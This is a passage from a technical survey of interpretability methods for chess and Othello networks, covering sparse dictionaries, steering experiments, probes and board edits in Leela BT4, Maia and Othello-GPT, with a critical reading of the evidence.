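The sum shows which squares an activation came from. Suppose a Lorsa feature at h7 gives d3, the bishop's square, a weight of 0.6, and the value there is 5. That square contributes 3.0. If the other squares have a total weight of 0.4 and a value of 0.5 each, together they contribute 0.2, and the activation is 3.2. He et al. call this breakdown the z-pattern. It is more informative than attention weights alone because it also includes the values the head carries from each square.

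Lorsa heads aren't fully independent, however. The reconstruction got much worse when He and colleagues gave each head a smaller set of query and key weights, so they kept these weights at full size and shared them between heads. In the language model Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replaced the 12 original ones in each layer, but they had only 96 sets of query and key weights. Heads that share a set attend to the same tokens and differ only in what they read and write.

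### Tracing features without patching

The Othello study just mentioned was the forerunner of this work on board games. It used an Othello-GPT with only six layers and 1.2 million parameters. The researchers trained a dictionary on the token embedding and on the output of every attention layer and MLP. These add up to the residual stream, so the input to a later layer can be split into features from earlier ones. They decided against decomposing the stream itself because dictionaries trained at different depths would use different features, so they couldn't simply subtract one layer's features from the next layer's.

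To explain an active feature, they work backward from it:

- For an attention output, they hold the attention weights fixed. The feature's activation (before the ReLU) is then a sum over earlier tokens and the features at those tokens.
- An attention score multiplies two vectors, so it splits into pairs of features, much like Leela's policy head.
- For an MLP, they write each neuron's output as its input times a factor and hold that factor fixed, as relevance propagation does.

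The last rule gives the contribution of a lower feature with activation $w_k$ and direction $d_k$ as

$$c_k = e \cdot W_{out}\big[(W_{in}\, w_k d_k) \odot \sigma(W_{in} x)\big]$$

where $e$ is the encoder direction of the feature to explain, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are the MLP's weights, $x$ is its full input and $\sigma$ gives the fixed factor for each neuron.

In one game, this method explained how the network recognizes that a disc has flipped. Three features from the first attention layer represented the last three moves, which lay on one line, and the colors of the discs. An MLP feature in the second layer combined them and marked the middle disc as flipped. In a less complete trace, the three largest contributors accounted for only a small part of the feature's activation. Most of the other contributors had the same or similar meanings, which the researchers attribute to redundancy.

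To test the MLP rule, they compared its results with those from removing each lower feature from the MLP's input and recomputing. For each of 180 features, they took the top five contributors by each method. The average overlap (shared contributors divided by all contributors on either list) was 0.68, about the same as for two lists that share four of their five contributors.

The rule fails when either of two features is enough on its own to produce the output. Suppose a unit computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ and both $a$ and $b$ are 1. The ReLU's input is −1, so its factor is zero, and the rule gives all the credit to the constant and none to either feature. Patching the features one at a time also misses them, because the output stays at 1. The paper recommends the method as an alternative that takes less compute than ablating features, and doesn't claim that it is better in general.

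Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3. It covers the MLPs of two adjacent layers, the fourth and fifth of eight, and has 8,192 features. It is a cross-layer transcoder, so a feature that reads from the fourth layer's input can help rebuild the outputs of both MLPs:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i W_i + b_i - \tau_i), \qquad \hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} \big(a_i W_{i \to j} + b_{i \to j}\big)$$

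The threshold $\tau_i$ is learned, and a separate penalty keeps activations sparse. This design suits a network that spreads one computation over several layers, because one feature can replace several near-identical ones.

The reconstruction error was 1.6% on outputs scaled to a variance of 1, so the transcoder explains about 98% of the variance. The reported sparsity is 0.90. If this means that a tenth of the features are active on a typical square, the transcoder uses hundreds of features at a time, which partly explains its accuracy. Many features fire on the squares involved in a fork or a pin. Others make sense only when one knows which square they fire on, as well as the position. Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary. They report no interventions on the features, so the transcoder shows what Maia-3 represents in these layers but not which features cause its moves.

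### Half a million features for BT4

Lin and colleagues trained one transcoder and one Lorsa module for each of BT4's 15 layers. Each module has 16,384 features (491,520 in total) and keeps 30 active per square. They trained the modules on 800 million square vectors from rated Lichess games, equivalent to 12.5 million full boards, and used another 100 million vectors for analysis. The Lorsa modules started from BT4's own query, key and smolgen weights so that their attention could account for the board's geometry.

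To label a feature, they looked at the squares where it was most active. They then wrote a rule for some of the labels, such as "active on squares that the player's own bishop can reach", and checked it on up to 1,000 activations. *Precision* is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. *Recall* is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. A feature counted as active if it exceeded 10% of its maximum. They published the results for 21 features, including these:

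| Module and layer | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, 0 | Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Lorsa, 0 | Square that an enemy rook covers along the rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Lorsa, 7 | Square that own bishop can reach | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Lorsa, 8 | Square that own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Transcoder, 1 | Square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Transcoder, 13 | Square where own queen or rook can mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
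| Transcoder, 14 | Source square of the top move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Transcoder, 14 | Landing square of the top move | 99.2% | 78.7% |

Almost all activations of simple features fit their labels, but for some tactical features a third don't. Lin and colleagues think this is partly because a strict yes-or-no rule counts weak activations on irrelevant squares as errors. They attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides one human concept into several narrower ones. The source-square feature, for instance, is active on fewer than 2% of the squares that its label describes. Its label is therefore a fair guess at what it means when it is active, but a square where it is inactive may still be a source square.

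Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, also scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and BT4's own MLP neurons 2.05. The players scored Lorsa features without seeing their z-patterns, which probably made those features harder to understand. They rated the learned features as more complex than the neurons (2.25 and 2.54 against 1.45), so the higher consistency doesn't come from the features being simpler. This is good evidence that the features are easier to interpret than MLP neurons, though the comparison didn't include attention heads.

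### Building a pathway

The basic intervention is steering. If a feature has activation $a$ and output direction $w$, steering changes the residual stream at that point to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, w$$

and lets the rest of BT4 run as usual. The stream already contains $a\,w$, so the feature's contribution becomes $(1 + \alpha)\,a\,w$. A factor of −1 removes it and +1 doubles it. Lin and colleagues measure the result in two ways:

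$$\mathrm{Eff}(f, m) = P_{\text{steered}}(m) - P(m), \qquad \mathrm{Eff}(f_i, f_j) = \frac{a_j^{\text{steered}} - a_j}{a_j}$$

The first is the change in the probability of move $m$, and the second is the relative change in a later feature's activation. When the factor is −1, a negative value means the removed feature had supported the move or the later feature.

A reasoning pathway for a move is a graph of the features with the largest effects. The algorithm is:

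1. Remove each active feature in turn and record the change in the move's probability.
2. Keep the 200 features with the largest influence.
3. Remove each of these in turn and record the relative change in every later one.
4. Draw an arrow wherever the change exceeds 10% of the later feature's activation.

Researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand to make the graph readable. The first step takes the most computation because each active feature needs its own run. With 64 squares, 30 modules and 30 active features per module at each square, one position can have up to 57,600 active features. Ranking them by gradient beforehand could shorten this list.

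An arrow in such a graph represents a total effect, so it can connect two features even if the first affects the second only through a third. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) instead uses graphs for language models in which each arrow represents a direct effect. The arrows' values are exact only when attention weights and normalization are held fixed, so the graph leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. Lin and colleagues' arrows include such effects but don't show the route an effect takes.

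The choice of −1 as the steering factor has some support. Lin and colleagues steered ten random features in each of 100 positions, using factors from −2 to 2. The average absolute correlation between the factor and the resulting probability was 0.96, so the responses were close to straight lines. This isn't very informative, because most random features have tiny effects, and almost any smooth response looks straight over a small range. In a more relevant test, they steered ten of the top 100 features for one move, and the correlation was also about 0.96.

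### The missed mate, feature by feature

The main case study uses the position in which BT4 gives 35.8% to fxg7+ and only 28.8% to the mate Qxh7+. Lin and colleagues tried these interventions (the log-odds are calculated from their probabilities):

| Intervention | Move | Probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block d3 → h7 in three bishop features | Qxh7+ | 28.75% → 23.35% | −0.28 |
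| Steer the bishop features at −2 | Qxh7+ | 28.75% → 0.7% | −4.05 |
| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | Qxh7+ | 28.75% → 9.32% | −1.37 |
| Remove the own-pawn feature on g2 | Qxh7+ | 28.8% → 90.6% | +3.17 |
| Copy the check-threat feature from g2 to g7 | fxg7+ | 35.78% → 32.58% | −0.14 |

The mate works because the bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. The three bishop features described earlier are Lorsa features that carry this information from d3 to h7. Setting the attention from h7 to d3 to zero in all three sharply lowered their activations, but reduced BT4's preference for the mate by only about five points. This shows that the features contribute to the decision. It also suggests that most of BT4's information about the bishop reaches the move some other way, since without that information the network should evaluate Qxh7+ as losing the queen.

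Steering with a factor of −2 has a much larger effect, but it is a different experiment because it changes the feature's contribution from $a\,w$ to $-a\,w$, which puts the opposite of the bishop signal into the stream. Feature activations in these dictionaries normally indicate that something is present, and the network may never produce a strongly negative one by itself. The fall to 0.7% therefore does not measure the share of the move's score that the bishop features supply.

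Lin and colleagues use the larger factor because the three features are near-copies. Their output directions have cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. If three such features each contribute 1 unit, steering one of them at −2 leaves a total of 1, which reasonably imitates the loss of two. But steering all three at −2 leaves −3, which completely reverses the original signal. The description does not make clear which version they used.

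The paper doesn't report the natural test, which is to multiply all three features by −1 together. If the move's probability changes linearly with the factor, it would fall by about 14 percentage points, to about 15%. If the log-odds change linearly instead, the probability would fall by about 24 points, to about 5%. Either effect would be substantial, so the bishop features probably matter, but the size of their effect depends on which assumption holds. The test would also need random directions at the same strength as placebo controls.

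Black's rook on f7 covers g7, but Black's knight on g7 blocks it from reaching h7. A Lorsa feature for rook coverage is active on g7 and inactive on h7. Copying its activation to h7 makes the network act as if the rook protected the pawn there. Four later features on h7 become inactive, including one for a queen attack supported along a diagonal, and the activation of a layer-13 feature that marks mating squares falls by 31.5%. The probability the network gives the mating move drops to 9.32%.

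This shows that BT4 would respond sensibly to a signal that h7 has a defender, but not that the feature contributed to the 28.75%, because the feature was inactive on h7 to begin with. The feature may also respond to something narrower than rook coverage, since its printed rule mentions an enemy knight where its label mentions a rook. Removing the knight from g7 would be a useful comparison, because it would give the rook a real line to h7.

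**The pawn.** The largest effect comes from the feature for White's own pawn on g2. As described earlier, zeroing it raises the mate about as much as removing the pawn from the board. The logits show where the two experiments differ:

| Move | Original logit | Change without the feature | Change without the pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 2.04 | +1.49 | +1.55 |
| fxg7+ | 2.26 | −3.05 | −4.55 |
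| Qxd7 | 1.95 | −4.19 | −3.37 |

Without the feature, the mate gains 4.54 on fxg7+, because the mate rises by 1.49 and the pawn capture falls by 3.05. If only the pawn capture had changed, the mate would have reached about 44%. With both changes it would have reached about 78%, and the fall of Qxd7 accounts for most of the remaining increase.

Zeroing the feature almost exactly reproduces the pawn's effect on the mate's logit. It reproduces only two thirds of the effect for fxg7+ and exceeds the effect by a quarter for Qxd7. The final probabilities of 90.6% and 91.7% are close partly because these errors offset each other and partly because probabilities near 1 change little when the logits change.

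Lin and colleagues conclude that the g2 pawn makes BT4 overvalue defense and miss the immediate win. They propose two mechanisms. First, removing the pawn feature weakens a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%. That feature tends to be more active when the queen is protected (correlation 0.52), so they think BT4 now treats the queen as unprotected and favors moving it. Second, a feature for enemy check threats disappears from g2 and appears on g7, which makes BT4 less likely to move the f6 pawn.

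Lin and colleagues tested both mechanisms, and the effects have the expected signs but are small. Steering the queen-exchange feature at −2 raised the mate by 3.62 points. The feature actually fell by 37%, which would produce only about 0.7 of the 61.8 points to be explained if the effect is linear. Copying the check-threat activation to g7 lowered fxg7+ by 3.2 points, whereas zeroing the pawn feature lowered it by almost 35. The two mechanisms may have larger effects together, but as measured they explain little of the change. The claim by Lin and colleagues that these results together establish a causal chain therefore seems too strong.

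"Overvaluing defense" is also only one interpretation of the logits. Most of the shift against fxg7+ comes from that move becoming less attractive, and it may well be a worse move when the king has lost the pawn in front of it. The blind spot is the low score for Qxh7+, which gets only 2.04 even though it wins immediately. The g2 pawn accounts for just 1.55 of the shortfall.

In another case, a mate in two that starts with a knight sacrifice on g6, the pathway contains a group of rook-attack features on h4, where the mating move will land. A Lorsa feature in the last layer passes information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues found the same kind of flow in T82 by patching, but here the features also label the information being passed. In a harder position, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight move that is the only way to keep White's advantage. Its pathway includes features for opening the d-file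 and for a future queen check on f7, but none for the way two knights cooperate against c3. The paper interprets these pathways in chess terms but doesn't test the interpretations with further interventions, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

### Do rival moves have separate pathways?

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of BT4's two favorite moves over many positions. *Path overlap* is the number of features that two pathways share, divided by the number in either, using the top 100 features of each. The last column converts this into the approximate number shared out of 100:

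| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (probabilities differ by over 80 points) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused (differ by less than 20 points) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

*Path cohesion* is the average effect of an earlier feature on a later one within the same pathway, and *path coupling* is the average effect between features of different pathways. Cohesion was higher than coupling in every group, at 67.1% compared with 1.8% in confident positions. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 evaluates candidate moves in parallel, using mostly separate features. Cruz similarly found that two lines of play hardly exchange information in one head of T82.

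The measures probably exaggerate the separation. Overlap depends on changes in probability, and when two moves hold most of the probability, anything that raises one lowers the other. If each list contains mainly features that support its move, as the small overlaps suggest, a feature is unlikely to be on both. Ranking features by their effect on the moves' logits would avoid this problem. In confident positions, the second move also has at most a 10% chance, so its top 100 features may include a lot of noise.

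A cohesion of 67.1% is surprisingly high, because it implies that removing one of 100 features changes a later one by two thirds on average. Two features of the method may inflate this figure. The measure divides by the later feature's activation, so a few weak features can dominate the average. Also, only 30 features per square stay active, so a tiny change that moves a feature from 30th to 31st place removes its entire activation. Using a median, or measuring activations before the selection step, would show how much of the 67.1% remains without these effects.

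Over 1,000 positions, the share of the features' total effect on the move's source and landing squares grows through the layers, approaching 100% in the last. The policy head reads only those two squares for each move, which almost guarantees the high share in the last layer. The gradual rise before it is more interesting because the design doesn't force earlier layers to gather information on those squares.

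### What the dictionary doesn't capture

The replacement modules reproduce BT4's layers only approximately. Their average error is below 30% of the output's length, and they explain at least 60% of the output's variance, with the lowest values for attention in the middle layers. Explained variance is the more important measure because it excludes the constant part of the output, which can't account for differences in move choice between positions. In the worst modules, the features leave up to 40% of the variation between positions unexplained.

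Steering adds to BT4's real residual stream, which still contains this error, so the measured effects are those of the actual network rather than an imperfect copy. However, a pathway can't include a cause that no feature represents. In the mate example, some of the bishop's missing influence could be in the error. He et al. found that the errors of Lorsa and of sparse autoencoders trained on the same attention layer point in similar directions, so training another kind of dictionary may not recover what is missing.

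Feature splitting affects the ranking of causes. If the dictionary has one feature for the g2 pawn but twenty for different kinds of bishop control, the pawn feature can top the list even when the bishop matters more, because each bishop feature has only a small effect. Some may not reach the top 200. Near-copies of a feature in different layers cause the same problem. The cross-layer design that Monroe and colleagues used would help with the copies, but not with the splitting. Grouping features before removing them would help with both, but someone would have to decide which features belong together.

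### Steering over many positions

Lin and colleagues' causal claims about particular features rest on a handful of positions. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested feature steering on a much larger scale in Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3. Maia-2 predicts human moves at 11 rating levels. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest level but finds the best move at higher ones.

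They trained a sparse autoencoder on Maia-2's activations and had a program label each position for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. For each concept, they picked the features most associated with it and amplified them. They chose the number of features and the strength on training positions, then measured the results on new ones. As a control, they put randomly chosen features through the same procedure:

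| | No steering | Random features | Concept features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% |
| Best move found, ratings 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% |

The last two rows cover only the rating levels at which Maia-2 had originally failed to find the best move. The concept features have a clearly larger effect than the random ones, so the content of a feature matters and not only the disturbance. This is stronger evidence than a case study for the general claim that such features influence moves.

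Amplifying a feature for a threatened knight shows that a stronger signal can get Maia-2 to save the knight. It doesn't show how much the feature contributed to the move Maia-2 chose without amplification, which is the question Lin and colleagues' removals address. Jiao and colleagues also selected positions where Maia-2 could already find a better move at a higher rating, so the success rate would likely be lower in positions it gets wrong at every rating.

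## Separating features the model uses from features that only correlate with the move

A property of the position can be easy to read from a network's activations and still have little effect on the move it plays. In Maia-2, for example, Jiao and colleagues froze everything except the last linear map, which turns the final vectors into moves, and retrained that map to pick the best move. In the lowest rating band, its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The frozen vectors therefore already contained most of the information needed to pick a better move, but the original map made little use of it. The retrained map is in effect a probe for the best move, and its accuracy is almost no guide to which move Maia-2 would play.

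### What a probe shows

A linear probe multiplies an activation by a learned matrix and turns the result into a probability for each label, such as "empty" or "white disc" for one square. High accuracy means a simple function of the activation predicts the label. The network may have computed the property to choose its move, or for some other purpose. It's also possible that the probe learned the task by itself, or that the property was already easy to read from the input.

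Control tasks test whether a probe is memorizing its labels by training the same kind of probe on randomized ones. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points and is probably memorizing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which studies probes in language models, also randomizes the direction itself and divides each lead over a control's average score by the spread of that control's scores. A lead of 0.3 is impressive if the control's scores vary by 0.05, but not if they vary by 0.2.

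An untrained network with the same design addresses the worry about the input. Random weights scramble the moves but don't erase them, so a probe can recover part of the board from a network that has learned nothing. Othello-GPT shows how large this part is. Li and colleagues trained linear probes and small two-layer networks to label every tile as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later used different labels. The lowest error rates over all layers were:

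| Probe | Network | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | Untrained | 26.7% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | Trained | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Untrained | 25.4% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Trained | 1.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | Trained | 0.4% |

The linear probe's 20.4% error is only about 6 points lower on the trained network than on an untrained one, although always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The nonlinear probe's 1.7% error is much stronger evidence, because on random weights that probe does barely better than the linear one.

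Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT when discs are labeled "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues had labeled them black and white, which led them to conclude that the model represents the board nonlinearly. Othello-GPT plays both sides in turn and records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Let $m$ be 1 for that player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let $s$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when $m \cdot s = 1$. A linear probe can't compute a product of two stored values, and it can't determine color from $m$ alone because half the discs with $m = 1$ are black.

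A failed probe can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues call this a danger of projecting our preconceptions. Their own directions may also be incomplete. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats them as projections of a richer structure, in which the directions for different squares share factors.

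The baseline for an untrained network is only 34% to 37% accurate, close to a random choice among three labels. A properly fitted probe should do better, since always answering "empty" is right 53% of the time. The fairer comparison is the baseline that gives each tile's most common state at that point in the game. It is right 61.8% of the time, and the linear probe easily beats it.

Probes are also useful references for learned dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports scores for both on a transformer trained on chess games. Linear probes scored 0.98 both at rebuilding the board and at covering a longer list of properties. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at rebuilding the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on an untrained network, but only 0.48 on the longer list. If a dictionary has no feature for a property, that is therefore weak evidence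 that the network doesn't represent it.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board it represents, Li and colleagues changed one tile in the activations and left the list of moves alone. If $x$ is the activation at the last move, $B'$ the board they want the network to act on, and $L$ the probe's error for that board, they repeatedly apply

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

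until the probe $p$ reports $B'$. They do this in one layer, let the network compute the next, and edit again, through to the last layer. Repeating the edit is necessary because the layers also draw on unedited information. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc on C4 to its original color, and only stopped doing so after further edits.

Nanda and colleagues add the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. They also found a direction for tiles that the last move flipped, which they subtract to undo a flip. All these tests compare the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, and count each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error.

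| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient steps, boards that it can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction, to change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction, to erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Subtracting the "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per board means about one illegal move in the top $N$ every 17 boards.

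The only baseline is the unedited network, and random edits of the same size might be a useful second one. But a random edit would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a board chosen in advance. The most convincing result is on boards that legal play can't reach, because Othello-GPT can't have seen them in training and still responds to them as the rules require.

The edits don't show that the network reads exactly the probe's direction. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers trained on a mixture of Othello variants, with a separate probe for each variant. Editing with the probe from the wrong variant worked nearly as well as with the right one, even for a pair of variants whose directions were only moderately similar. This is plausible because, if the network reads direction $u$, adding $\alpha w$ shifts that reading by $\alpha\, (w \cdot u)$, which can be large enough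 for the edit to work even when $w$ is only partly aligned with $u$.

### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues turned these edits into an attribution method. For a move $p$ and each tile $s$ on the board, they change the tile's state in the activations, rerun the later layers and record

$$S_s = P(p) - P(p \text{ after editing } s)$$

A high value means the network gives the move a lower probability when it represents that tile differently. Coloring the board with these values gives a latent saliency map. The map attributes the move to the network's representation of the board, whereas the attributions in earlier sections were to heads, neurons or past moves.

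For the Othello-GPT trained on random legal games, the attribution map highlights almost only the tiles that make the move legal. A reader who knew Othello could guess the training target from it. For the version trained on championship games, the map also highlights many tiles that don't affect legality, which fits a network that predicts what strong players choose.

These maps measure changes in a move's probability, so they understate a tile's effect when that probability is near 0 or 1. Each value also comes from changing a single tile, so if two lines of discs each make a move legal, the tiles in both lines may get values near zero.

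*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that later work by Vafa and others found that the championship version doesn't treat the same board as the same state when different moves led to it. A map of this version may therefore depend on those moves as well as on the board, which is another reason to be more cautious about the championship maps.

### Readable after its last use

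Editing every layer from some point onward shows that the network uses its representation of the board, but not which layers matter. To find out, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. They took two alternative moves at the same point in a game and edited the activation after one to match the board after the other. They then compared the network's scores with those it normally gives after that other move. Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two of the eight layers, although the probe's accuracy there was 99.5%, as high as in any other layer.

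This can happen because a layer adds to the residual stream and doesn't normally erase what is already there, so a probe can still read the board after the last component that needs it. The final layer's result is almost inevitable, since only normalization and a linear readout follow it, and neither can compute whether discs form an enclosed line. The seventh layer's result is more informative because one full layer still follows it.

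Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer transformer played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could read much of the board from it, but editing the represented board had no useful effect. They describe this network as representing the board without using it. It could hardly have used the board, because the board first becomes readable after the only layer. Their network with four layers and one head per layer did respond to the edits, so a model doesn't have to be large to use the board.

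### Moves that come before the board

Nanda and colleagues found evidence that late in the game, Othello-GPT doesn't always work out its moves from the complete board. For each position, they compared the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 tiles right with the earliest at which the logit lens ranked every legal move above every illegal one. If the moves depended on the complete board, the probe should succeed first. From about move 30, the halfway point, the logit lens often succeeded first, and this became more common toward the end of the game.

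Getting all 64 tiles right is a strict requirement, but the pattern remained when it was loosened to 90% of the tiles, or to only the tiles that make the legal moves legal. A simpler rule might well suffice at this stage, because few tiles are empty and an empty one is increasingly likely to be a legal move. The network could combine "empty" with a fact such as "next to the opponent's discs" without needing the whole board.

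A board representation that is complete only at layer 6 can't have caused moves that were already settled at layer 4. But editing that representation after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits operate in parallel, or that the model makes a simple early guess and later refines it using the board.

The edits can't easily distinguish between these possibilities, because adding "mine" for a tile at every layer, including early ones, also changes the input to any shortcut that reads that tile. A successful edit shows that the network responds to represented tiles, but not whether it first builds a representation of the complete board. Hazineh and colleagues found weaker effects late in the game, but they edited a single layer and used a different measure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

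### Why networks hold features that don't help with the next move

Some squares on an Othello board have no bearing on which moves are legal right now, yet a probe can read them too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by tracing where the training signal for a feature comes from. They divide the gradient for a feature at move $i$ into three parts:

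- *Direct*: the feature helps predict the next move.
- *Pre-cached*: later moves can attend back to move $i$ and use the feature there.
- *Shared*: the same weights run at every point in the game, so a computation that helps elsewhere also runs here.

They measure each part by blocking gradients along the corresponding paths. For a feature direction $w$, they then train a second network with the same random seed and the same order of games. At every step, they calculate how far each part of the update moves the feature toward its value in the finished network. The 95% intervals for the totals, with positive numbers meaning that a part helped to build the feature, were:

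| Training signal | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the legal moves, most of the signal comes from shared weights and a little from preparing for later moves. Probes also read these squares less accurately than the others, and the gap grows with depth. This helps explain why other researchers found Othello-GPT's board representation fragile, especially for different boards with the same legal moves. Predicting the next move doesn't directly require the network to distinguish these boards.

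An attribution that looks only at the current move would call such a feature unused, even if a move ten turns later depends on it. Rofin and colleagues offer a simple check for networks too large to retrain. They remove a feature at position $i$ and compare the change in later predictions with the change in the next one:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the KL divergence between the predictions for token $j$ with and without the feature. A large $Q$ suggests that the feature mostly affects later predictions. This method has been applied to a language model, but it could also be used on Othello-GPT.

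Leela evaluates each position separately, so its activations can't be used for a later prediction. But it runs the same weights on all 64 squares, so a feature could appear on squares where it doesn't help. Some features may also exist mainly for the value head, which predicts the result of the game.

Cao and colleagues studied a related feature, whether a move already played was legal. Othello-GPT rarely plays illegal moves (the probability peaks at 7.1%, on move 58), so they examined games that contain one. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and separate three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied tile, enclosing no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make.

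They also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how much the layer-5 activation changes from one move to the next, $\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$, and compares the four steps before a move with the four that start with it. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With features from the best sparse autoencoder, this rose to about 75%.

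None of these experiments changes an activation, and Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work. Unusual steps may be a reaction to an input unlike the training games, whether or not any part of the network represents the rule. Cao and colleagues suggest pushing activations toward each kind of violation as the next experiment. If the network then makes that kind of illegal move, the direction of the push has some influence on its play.

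### A patch that moves the wrong feature

An intervention avoids this problem only if it changes the intended feature and nothing else that affects the output. It can easily fail to do so, as in the toy case with 1,000 positions, where the logit is 3A and B only tends to be active when A is.

A common way to get a feature's direction is to take the average activation over positions where the feature is on and subtract the average over positions where it is off. Suppose a researcher does this for B. A is on in 450 of the 500 positions with B, an average of 0.9, and in 50 of the 500 without B, an average of 0.1, so the difference is 0.8 along A and 1 along B. Adding this difference to a position's activation raises the logit by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and the researcher concludes that B matters, even though B has no effect on the logit.

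A random direction is the usual control. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random vector of the same length (1.28) typically has a component of only 1.28/√1024 = 0.04 along A. The comparison looks like this:

| Change to the activation | Along A | Along B | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for B | +0.8 | +1 | +2.4 |
| Random direction, typical size | ±0.04 | ±0.04 | ±0.12 |
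| Mean difference for A | +1 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| B alone | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The direction for B has 20 times the effect of the random direction, so the random control wrongly suggests that the model uses B. The direction for A, which happens to have the same length, has a larger effect than the direction for B, so using it as the control would rightly cast doubt on that conclusion. A direction for a different property, used as a control, is called a placebo direction. The name is a little misleading here, since the direction for A has a real effect.

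A researcher who already suspects A can do better by comparing only positions with the same value of A. Among the 500 positions where A is on, those with and without B differ by (0, 1), and adding that difference changes nothing. Real chess positions may have dozens of candidates for A, and no one can hold them all fixed.

Using a probe's weights instead of the mean difference works in the toy case because the best linear predictor of B uses only B's coordinate. It stops working once the activation stores B imprecisely. If we add noise with a variance of 0.25 to B's coordinate, the best linear probe puts a weight of about 0.59 on A and only 0.26 on B. The weight on A improves the prediction of B, but it also makes the probe's direction point mostly along A.

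### Pins in a searchless chess transformer

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* is the clearest chess example of these problems. It studies absolute pins in the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, which chooses its moves by value. In an absolute pin, a piece can't leave a line because it shields its own king from an enemy bishop, rook or queen.

A linear probe detected pins much better than three baselines, each of which controls for a different explanation. A probe on the bitboard, a list of which piece stands where, measures how well a probe can guess pins without computing the relation between the three pieces involved. A probe on an untrained network measures how much random mixing of that list would add. A probe trained on random labels measures how much the probe can memorize. The network therefore seems to represent pins in a form that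 its input doesn't provide.

Next, mean-difference patching along the pin direction substantially changed the network's value predictions. The network divides the range of possible values into buckets, and the patch often changed which bucket ranked highest. Many researchers would stop after showing that the probe is accurate, that patching affects the output and that random directions have less effect.

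The placebo was a direction for the broader property that an enemy sliding piece stands on a line with the king. This alignment occurs in every absolute pin, but also in positions without one. At the same magnitude, the alignment direction had a larger effect than the pin direction, even though the two were almost orthogonal.

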